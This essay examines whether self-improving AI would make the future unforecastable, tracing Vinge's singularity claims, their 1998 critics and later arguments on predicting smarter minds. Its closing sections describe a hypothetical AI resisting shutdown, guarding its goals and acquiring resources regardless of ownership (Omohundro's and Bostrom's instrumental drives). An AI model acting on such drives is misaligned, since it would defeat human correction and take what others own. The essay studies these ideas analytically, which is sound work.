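# Whether self-improving intelligence would make the future impossible to forecast

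## What an unforecastable discontinuity would be

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the name "technological singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the change that would follow it. The term usually covers two ideas. The first is that progress will break sharply with its past rate once machines can design better machines, and the second is that nobody living before the break can forecast what comes after it. The first idea does not imply the second, though people who accept the first often take the second for granted. A very fast change can be easy to foresee, and many people have been baffled by slow changes they lived through.

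### How AI could improve AI

AI can do some of the intellectual work of building better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives examples from the past decade. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce its errors, and in 2016 researchers used AI to find better rules for making these adjustments. Much of a network's computing consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and in 2022 AI found a more efficient way to do that. By 2026 AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Chalmers (2010) considers a hardware route, in which human-level AI designs processors and then runs on them, so that each new chip speeds up the design of the next.

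Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord uses the term broadly, to include laboratories where people still do almost everything, laboratories where AI does everything, and gains that soon taper off. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't by itself imply rapid progress. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up AI development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, however long it took to develop.

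A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend far larger than its past rate would produce in the same time. Growth at a steady rate is not a discontinuity, however steep. A quantity that has doubled every year for twenty years has grown about a millionfold. Another doubling next year would continue the trend, while a thousandfold increase would be a discontinuity. Some writers use the word more loosely. Thorstad (2024), for instance, describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", which is harder to check because no single trend measures human history.

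The most extreme version of the idea comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the design work. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so in this model computing speed goes to infinity four years after AI reaches human level. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, but "vertical asymptote" is the safer term here because Vinge uses "singularity" differently. Chalmers calls this process a speed explosion and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting it out in 1985. He points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since AIs could think faster without thinking better.

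Hardly anyone believes in a literal infinity, and Ord is not sure that a single person working in the field does. Researchers typically expect the model to stop matching reality before the date when it reaches infinity. But Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the mathematical sense of "singularity" has led people to assume that the whole idea requires something infinite, and to ignore it as unphysical.

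### From von Neumann's conversation to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, who had been his colleague and friend for 25 years. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which made it seem that the human race was nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in the form we know. Ulam did not explain the phrase, but in complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, so the two mathematicians may have had wild behavior in mind as much as speed.

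Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. It is a paraphrase, does not mention intelligent machines, and concerns whether human affairs could continue, not whether anyone could forecast them. Von Neumann was not sceptical about forecasting. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct", though the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war did not come.

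In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he declined to guess how later ones would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His ignorance was limited, though, because he still forecast that, after the first one, machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

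Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, borrowing the metaphor from black holes, which have a singularity at the centre. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that there the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". In the 1993 essay that spread the term, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge applied this idea to human events and expected "a throwing away of all the previous rules", possibly in an instant. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a later lecture, explains the word more moderately. A mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, without anything necessarily becoming infinite. A physical one is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less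 knowable/predictable than before", which still allows for some prediction.

### Three claims in one word

By the late 1990s the word covered so much that people were talking past one another. Sandberg later counted nine meanings in the literature. The most useful separation came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, in a comment on Vinge that appears in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom found at least three distinct things that people might mean:

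- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all three claims. Bostrom called it a purely verbal question whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and Unpredictability failed, though he thought it worth settling so that people know what they are disagreeing about. However "singularity" is defined, each claim can hold without the others.

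| Case | Very fast progress | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms copy human-level AI workers by the million | Yes | No | No |
| Machine ability rises in a straight line past the human level | No | Yes | No |
| Politics runs at its usual pace and turns on accidents | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's view in 1998 | Plausible | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Vinge's view, as Bostrom read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

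Sandberg concludes from a review of growth models that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied, as it could be with AI. The copied workers would not need any ability that people lack. An economist who knew how fast firms could make copies and how much each copy produced could estimate the growth in advance. Bostrom's example of rapid progress without superintelligence was nanotechnology, machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. He thought it would make progress very fast by the standards of the time, but that the design problems would be so large that several years would probably pass before it made most things.

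Sandberg calls the straight-line model a linear takeover and traces it to a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays fixed at some level X, while machine intelligence starts at a much lower level a and gains the same amount b every year. Machines reach the human level after (X − a)/b years. If X is 100, a is 10 and b is 2, that takes 45 years, and anyone who knew the three numbers could calculate the date at the start. Progress never accelerates, but people might still be astonished, because they notice differences near the human level far more readily than differences well below it. Machines would seem stuck for decades and then seem to leap, so public surprise is poor evidence of a discontinuity.

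Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and observed that the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a writer who extends a smooth curve of computing power to a date in the 2040s is making a forecast, and so cannot also hold that forecasting has become impossible. An argument against one claim may also not apply to the others. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can do everything a human mind does. If sound, his argument would count against Superintelligence, but it would not affect the claims about copied workers or political accidents.

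### What "cannot be forecast" might mean

The weather is unpredictable in some ways but not others. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on the second Tuesday of next July. The atmosphere magnifies tiny errors in today's measurements, and after roughly two weeks a forecast for a particular day is hardly better than a guess based on the time of year. But we can predict that July in Paris will be much warmer on average than January, because the sun will be higher and the days longer, and measurement errors don't affect either.

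So someone can know the broad course of a process without knowing its details. Transpolitica, a futurist group, argues similarly in *What is the Singularity?* that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond anything we now conceive, and expect profound changes as a result, without being able to name any of those ideas. The comparison with weather is limited, because meteorologists have records of many Julys and understand how the sun affects them, whereas nobody has records of earlier intelligence explosions. Anyone hoping to forecast the broad course of events after one has to identify a cause that plays the sun's role, and argue for it without past cases.

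Being unable to forecast the date of an event is different from being unable to forecast its details, and it matters less than it may seem. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, separate dated predictions (an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000) from scenarios, which are conditional. One of their scenarios is that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is easy to copy and cheap to run. Somebody with no idea of the year can still know that a conditional like this is true, and can plan around it. It is also possible to forecast the date without the details. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, although he thought the aftermath was unknowable.

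A discontinuity could also mean that the future is hidden from humans in particular. Steven0461's *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012), an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual argument that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. That seems right, but being unable to predict every move of a greater mind doesn't rule out predicting some of the results, which is what a forecaster usually wants. This kind of limit also depends on who is forecasting. In a message that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, passed on to a mailing list, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, which recedes as you approach it.

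The most sweeping possibility is that forecasting is impossible in principle, so that no mind, however capable, could work out what follows even with all the evidence available beforehand. This would require a reason unrelated to human limits, such as real randomness in the events that matter or a computation that nobody could finish before those events took place. The machines' intelligence would not by itself make forecasting impossible in this sense.

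These distinctions leave two positions worth arguing about. Strong unforecastability is the claim that nobody can know anything useful in advance about what follows the discontinuity. Weak unforecastability is the claim that people can forecast what follows, but less reliably or in less detail than they could forecast past change. Being unable to predict details or dates supports only the weak claim. The strong claim requires a barrier that prevents humans, or any mind, from forecasting the broad course of events as well as the particulars.

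If strong unforecastability held, nobody could aim any preparation at a particular outcome. Bostrom concluded in 1998 that we would then have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. If strong unforecastability is false, human choices made beforehand may help decide which of several futures arrives. That is why Bostrom, in a mailing-list message from the same period, wanted to know what the possibilities were.

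In a 1998 reply to Bostrom and other critics, Vinge called the mild form of the claim "still very credible". This form holds that progress made by superhuman minds would differ in kind from earlier progress and be harder to know about. He wrote that he still found the strong form intuitively appealing, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it.

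## Vinge's case that the future would be unknowable

Vinge stated the claim of strong unforecastability firmly, though he never claimed to have a conclusive argument for it. He told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, archived in Elon University's collection of predictions, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 2003 he told Blaschke, in the interview *Vernor Vinge*, that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. He gave his fullest reasons in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he presented in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. There he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, and expected the creation of minds greater than ours to cause it.

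### From superhuman minds to discarded models

Vinge saw four ways to create superhuman minds. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He thought enhancing people would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

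The routes aren't independent, which weakens Vinge's argument that having several made it more likely that one would work. By his own account, the first three all needed computer hardware to keep improving. In notes written in 2003 and published with a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route indirectly needed this too. He considered the strongest argument against a singularity to be that people might have all the hardware they wanted but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same amount, so hardware that doubled every two years would bring steady improvement rather than runaway growth.

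Vinge argued that if one of the routes does work, further improvements would come faster. Natural selection tests a new trait by letting animals live or die with it, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run the test in their heads. Someone wondering whether a log will hold her weight can imagine crossing it and decide not to try. Vinge thought this ability lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such simulations much faster than a human brain would have a similar advantage over people, and could use it to design a still better mind in even less time.

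*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge used Stone Age hunters as an analogy. Evolution can adapt one animal to hunt another, but it takes a very long time, whereas people could learn. To the animals around them, they must have seemed impossibly quick to adapt. By analogy, Vinge could imagine the whole transition to superhuman intelligence taking about a hundred hours, though most of his friends thought that very unlikely.

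The argument so far is only about speed, so Vinge's third step has to show that people could not foresee the result. At the singularity, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His clearest reason, given in the magazine *Locus* in 2001, was that "the creative impetus would not be from us", which would make what followed in some sense unknowable. People who forecast technology have always had the advantage that inventors had minds like their own, wanted much the same things and got stuck on the same kinds of problem. Forecasters would lose that advantage once something smarter than people did the inventing. For the same reason, Vinge separated his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

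### A place where a simple model fails

In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge wrote that the creation of greater-than-human intelligences would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The 1993 essay doesn't mention black holes, but people kept using the comparison, basing it on one of two different parts of a black hole.

At the singularity in the centre of a black hole, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it falsely suggests something infinite.

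On this reading, the metaphor supports a weaker claim than strong unforecastability. Physicists often treat a singularity in a theory as a fault in the theory. The Institute for Advanced Study describes an early model of the atom that contained singularities. Nobody considered them a realistic prediction, and over a few decades physicists developed quantum theory, which describes atoms more accurately and without singularities. If present models of human affairs fail at some point, somebody may likewise find a better one. To support strong unforecastability, Vinge must also claim that no human could find or understand the better model.

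The other part is the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. steven0461 states the event horizon thesis as the claim that we cannot see past the arrival of superintelligence, just as we cannot see past this boundary. That sounds more absolute, since better theories won't let an outsider see in, but a physicist outside can still use general relativity to calculate what would happen to a probe just after it fell through.

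When Vinge first used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the name. Moravec expected the change to seem smooth to anyone taking part, and Vinge told Orban that Moravec had said "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

Vinge kept the word "singularity" rather than adopt "horizon," for reasons he gave in a 1998 message that Hanson passed on. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which the flexible human mind had accommodated, and he expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also implies that whoever crosses it remains the same person. Vinge's example was a four-cell embryo that grows into a child. He thought the change too large to call the child just an enhanced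 embryo, though one could argue for doing so.

### Dogs, goldfish and flatworms

When Vinge asked himself what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he answered that he had "only analogies to point to". Most of them were about animals. He told Orban in an interview that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" and concluded that long-term thinking is impractical if a singularity is coming.

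But a superhuman machine might think like a person, only much faster, and people could understand such a machine. Vinge called this weak superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner could do nearly two years of planning in what felt like one minute to the masters, and would presumably find a way out. The masters could still follow the plan afterwards if somebody explained it slowly enough.

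Strong superhumanity would involve more than faster thinking. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would "add up to any human insight". He plainly expected the answer to be no. Extra speed would give the dog more of the thoughts that dogs can have, but not a proof that there is no largest prime number. In an aside he allowed that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. So the dog is limited by the way its mind works, and more time wouldn't change that. If people are to a superintelligence as dogs are to people, even a thousand years of preparation wouldn't help a human forecaster.

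People have used language, writing and mathematics to understand many things that their ancestors' brains did not evolve to handle. Hanson objected in 1998 that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way, though slowly. Comparisons with animals can't refute this objection, because they assume that the gap between humans and superhuman minds will be like the gap between animals and humans.

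Vinge did try to describe strong superhumanity. He expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Most forecasters assume that people are separate and persist over time. An economist, for example, counts workers and estimates what they will want to buy. If minds merged and divided by the hour, there might be no correct number of workers. Vinge thought even the ideas of good and evil would fit such minds poorly, because those ideas depend on minds being isolated and unchanging, with limited communication between them. This may be his most interesting argument, since it suggests that people would lack the right questions as well as the answers.

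Vinge nevertheless made forecasts about the post-human world. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies to critics, he compared that world to bacteria, which pass genetic material around so freely that the losers of a competition still contribute to later solutions. He thought such a world would be frightening but need not be cruel. He called it only one possible scenario, but this kind of speculation is still hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can know anything useful about a post-human future.

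### The wall that science-fiction writers met

Vinge had also run into the problem when writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, but he never wrote the important sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference website about AI and mathematics, quotes Vinge's recollection of how Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

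By 1993 Vinge thought other writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, were meeting "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a time after humans, and now even interplanetary ones did.

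Science fiction writers found ways to avoid depicting an unknowable future. In his 1983 column, Vinge advised that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to keep the world intelligible. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides space into zones that limit how far technology can progress. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters in *Marooned in Realtime* spend the singularity in suspended animation.

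The writers' difficulty is evidence that something becomes hard to imagine, but novelists need much more than forecasters do. They need particular characters who do particular things for reasons readers can follow. Readers were also part of the trouble. Vinge complained to Blaschke that "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". So someone might forecast a future quite well and still be unable to write a readable novel about it.

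### Predicting a smarter mind

Later writers turned Campbell's point into something closer to a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* supplies some conditions that the argument needs. Put together, it goes like this:

1. In some complicated domain, a superintelligence makes better choices than any unaided person can.
2. Anyone who can predict a choice can make the same choice.
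3. Suppose that an unaided person could always predict the superintelligence's choices in that domain.
4. By doing whatever she predicted, she could choose as well as the superintelligence.
5. That contradicts the first premise, so no unaided person can always predict its choices.

Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves.

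The domain has to be complicated because people can already play simple games like noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. The word "unaided" matters because a person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper, as a reader commenting on Arbital's page correctly pointed out. This would take far too long to be useful. The choices are therefore still predictable in principle, and the argument is about what a lesser mind can work out for itself in the time available.

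The argument also shows only that predictions must sometimes fail. A good club player might guess most of Deep Blue's moves, since many positions have one obvious reply, and still lose every game because of the few she missed. Yampolskiy accepts that people could predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance, but he rules out doing so precisely and consistently.

The argument doesn't apply to results. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and the stronger a chess program is, the more confident its programmers can be that it will win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have identical expectations about the two programs' next moves, but you expect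 to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Later in the game, when your probabilities are no longer equal, one of the programs may play a move you thought very unlikely. Your chances have probably got worse if it was Deep Blue, which must have found something you missed, and better if it was RandomBlue. You can therefore know a good deal about how the game will end that you couldn't have learned from your predictions of single moves.

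A defender of Vinge can reply that chess is too easy a case. The programmers chose Deep Blue's goal, and the rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning. Yampolskiy quotes another Arbital entry about agents that know facts people don't, and that win by methods people could not have invented and would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. Nobody in the tenth century could have listed what people would be able to do in the twentieth, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. If the superintelligence's goals were unknown as well, an observer couldn't say what winning would mean. This is probably the best case for the strong claim that the future can't be forecast, but it requires nearly complete ignorance of both what the superintelligence wants and what the world allows. An observer who knew its goals could expect it to achieve them somehow, and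 even one who didn't could use knowledge of the physical limits to rule out many futures.

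## The case that much would stay predictable

Several of Vinge's critics thought people could forecast a good deal about a world with superintelligence, because they could know something about its goals and limits. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the singularity, hoping for a more critical discussion than the subject usually got. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate open to anyone followed on the Extropians mailing list, which attracted people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits. Hanson edited the resulting collection, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge noticed that this group mostly objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas he was used to meeting people who doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind.

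### The critics of 1998

Bostrom thought that the values of a superintelligence's builders would largely determine what happened next. A superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world as it wished. Unless its builders made a serious mistake, it would want what they had intended, and it would have no reason to give up its deepest values later. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and work out what the world would contain if each of them prevailed. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, meaning that the future has a fairly small number of possible tracks and that once events are on one, they follow it to the end.

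Bostrom admitted that knowing the track might not tell us much. Someone could know that the builders valued pleasure above everything else and still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to know what living there felt like. In that sense, he allowed, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, though we could still predict many things about their behaviour. The condition that builders make no mistakes matters more. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches, and found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. But if builders can produce such a thing by accident, the list of likely human values no longer covers all the tracks.

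Hanson disputed the animal comparisons. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish apparently can't think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express almost any claim and systems that can express only a few, and humans are already in the first group. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. He therefore expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear the further ahead we look, as it always has, without a sudden limit.

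Hanson's argument is more convincing about the general nature of greater minds than about their particular plans, because even if an idea can be expressed, people may not understand it in time.

Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the mailing-list debate, doubted that even insects are as helpless as the analogy requires. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is thinking, but it avoids large animals, which works rather well because some people try to catch butterflies. Its crude model of the world correctly predicts the few things that matter to it. People might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

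The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unknowable" meant. He argued that to predict something is to give different probabilities to different futures, and that we can rarely be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anybody following the campaign could see that he very probably would. If we could predict nothing about a world with superintelligence, we would have no grounds for thinking any future more likely than any other. Nielsen found that ridiculous, since we can at least rule some futures out.

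His examples came from physics and computer science. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry a message into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible even for a superintelligence. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to find more such limits without new physics. Other limits come from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. One example is the problem of finding the output of a logic circuit that is far too big to write out and is given as a compressed description instead. No ordinary or quantum computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently.

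Chaos limits prediction even in everyday systems. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so nobody could predict its path for more than about 12 bounces.

Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions. For example, the speed of light means that no probe will reach the nearest star in less than four years, but we can't use it to predict who will own the probe or whether governments will still exist.

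### What Vinge gave up

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is weak unforecastability, because less understandable progress is still partly understandable. He still favoured the strong claim, but only as an intuition.

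Vinge also conceded some details. He had once suggested, possibly through a character in a story, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively check. He now agreed that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain. In reply to Hanson, he wrote that a more "level-headed" view of superhumans had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious. If the same were true of a superhuman mind, its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but its unconscious processes would be enormously more capable. It would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found "fairly imaginable".

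Vinge conceded that speculating about superhumans, which he enjoyed, would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be gradual. That can only be true if some speculation has a chance of being right.

Hanson was nearly satisfied by 7 September, when he wrote that Vinge evidently didn't mean "unknowable" literally and that the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants' world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving technology, but Vinge thought that much change could follow within a few years of the first superhuman AIs, and Hanson wanted an argument for that. By 16 September he had given up, concluding that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

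That is a little harsh, since Vinge had also claimed that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But neither he nor his critics proposed a way to measure how much harder, so the weak claim could mean anything from slightly harder to almost impossible.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

The critics showed that some knowledge was possible, but they didn't explain how a lesser mind could have useful knowledge of a greater one's behaviour. Deep Blue's programmers had such knowledge, since they could expect it to win without foreseeing its moves. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gave an everyday example ten years later. Suppose you are visiting an unfamiliar city and a friend drives you to the airport. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. You could make the same prediction if your friend lived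 on the other side of the city and every turn were different.

Forecasters usually describe the present and then work forward step by step. But if a friend is driving you to the airport, you can predict that you will get there without knowing the route or the starting point, as long as you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans competently and knows the roads. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this is unremarkable, because a thermostat works the same way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room next week without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison shows how ordinary this kind of forecast is.

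Chess ratings put a number on it. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For two equal players D is 0, and each has an expected score of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)) = 1/1.01, about 0.99, so the stronger player should collect about 99 points from 100 games.

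A spectator can do this calculation before the match without knowing the rules, but even the weaker player, who knows them, can't predict the moves that will win those games.

The ratings come from past games, though, and there is no record of contests with superintelligences, so a forecaster has to argue that the gap would be wide. The calculation also assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. Suppose you know that a program is 800 points stronger than its opponent, but you think there is an even chance that somebody has set it to lose. It can always lose by resigning, so its expected score is roughly ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0, or about 0.5, the same as if the players were equal. You can still predict that the game probably won't be a draw, but you can't predict who will win.

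Chess is also unusual in that spectators mostly care about the result. Anyone living alongside a superintelligence would care a great deal about how it achieved its goals. If its goal is to eliminate a disease, an observer can expect the disease to disappear, but curing all the patients and killing them would both achieve that. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine all the moves a strong chess program might make, but does know that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence with access to the wider world would have many more options, including some that nobody had thought to rule out.

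An AI system that designs its own successor would face the same difficulty as the novice. Arbital notes that such a system has to approve a smarter successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. If no mind could know anything useful about a smarter one, each round of recursive self-improvement would be a gamble, and an AI with any goal would have reason to hesitate before building a successor that might not share it. This argument counts against the idea that greater intelligence is opaque simply because it is greater. It doesn't prove that people could forecast the outcome, since an AI might understand its successor's design far better than they would.

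### What almost any goal would require

A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's goal may still be able to guess some of the steps towards it. Somebody leaving London might be going to Rome, Tokyo or Lima, but will probably take a passport and some money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), where he asked whether anyone could predict a system's behaviour after many generations of self-improvement. He answered that self-improvement would make systems converge on a single architecture.

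His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It comes from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it would play no more games. With more energy and computing power it could play more and better chess, so it will try to get them, whoever they belong to. A change to its goal would mean less chess in future, so it will protect the goal. Better software would help it in every later game, so it will try to improve itself. The same argument applies to a robot whose goal is to prove theorems or collect stamps. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls these tendencies "drives" and warns that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm.

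Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into an explicit forecasting method in *The Superintelligent Will*, which describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will try to do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they make it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives. If neither applies, we can look for means that would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses five such means, along with circumstances in which each would lose its appeal.

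| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An AI that still exists can go on working towards its goal | A copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with different goals would work towards those | Others will make deals only with an AI that adopts promise-keeping as a goal |
| Thinking better | Better decisions make success more likely | Reliable expert advice is available more cheaply |
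| Better technology | The same materials produce more | Developing it costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Almost any project can use more matter and energy | Rivals have already taken everything within reach |

This method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them reach their goals. A growing gap in intelligence therefore makes part of the future easier to predict, although Vinge expected it to hide the future.

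In 1998 Bostrom forecast, with reasonable confidence, that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave his reasoning in a 2012 paper. Once a superintelligence can build a probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually bring it the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared about only one small region could use the extra matter to defend that region or to compute better ways of arranging it. The 2012 paper limits the forecast to a superintelligence without serious rivals, and Bostrom thought that competition between several would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understood. He also warned that knowing a superintelligence would seek resources doesn't reveal how it would get them, since it might exploit physics that people haven't discovered.

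Some goals don't favour these means. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so if they deliberately chose ones that limit an AI's growth, it wouldn't matter that most possible goals would encourage it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to formalise them mathematically. A proof that AIs will pursue these means would still need an assumption about which goals they will have.

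### Whether anyone could know the goal

All these forecasts depend on a superintelligence pursuing some goal consistently. Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will pay to travel from each city to the one you prefer, and end up back where you started with less money. Other people can exploit such preferences, and competition tends to remove them. An AI that could inspect its own design would look for weaknesses of this kind before anybody exploited them, and fix them if that didn't take too many resources. It would end up behaving as though it gave every outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and tried to maximize the expected score.

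Bostrom was less sure than Omohundro that an AI would remove all its inconsistencies. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them may lose little by keeping them, and it avoids the work of fixing them. So Omohundro's argument gives a reason to remove the inconsistencies whose harm outweighs the effort of fixing them, and an AI might keep the rest indefinitely.

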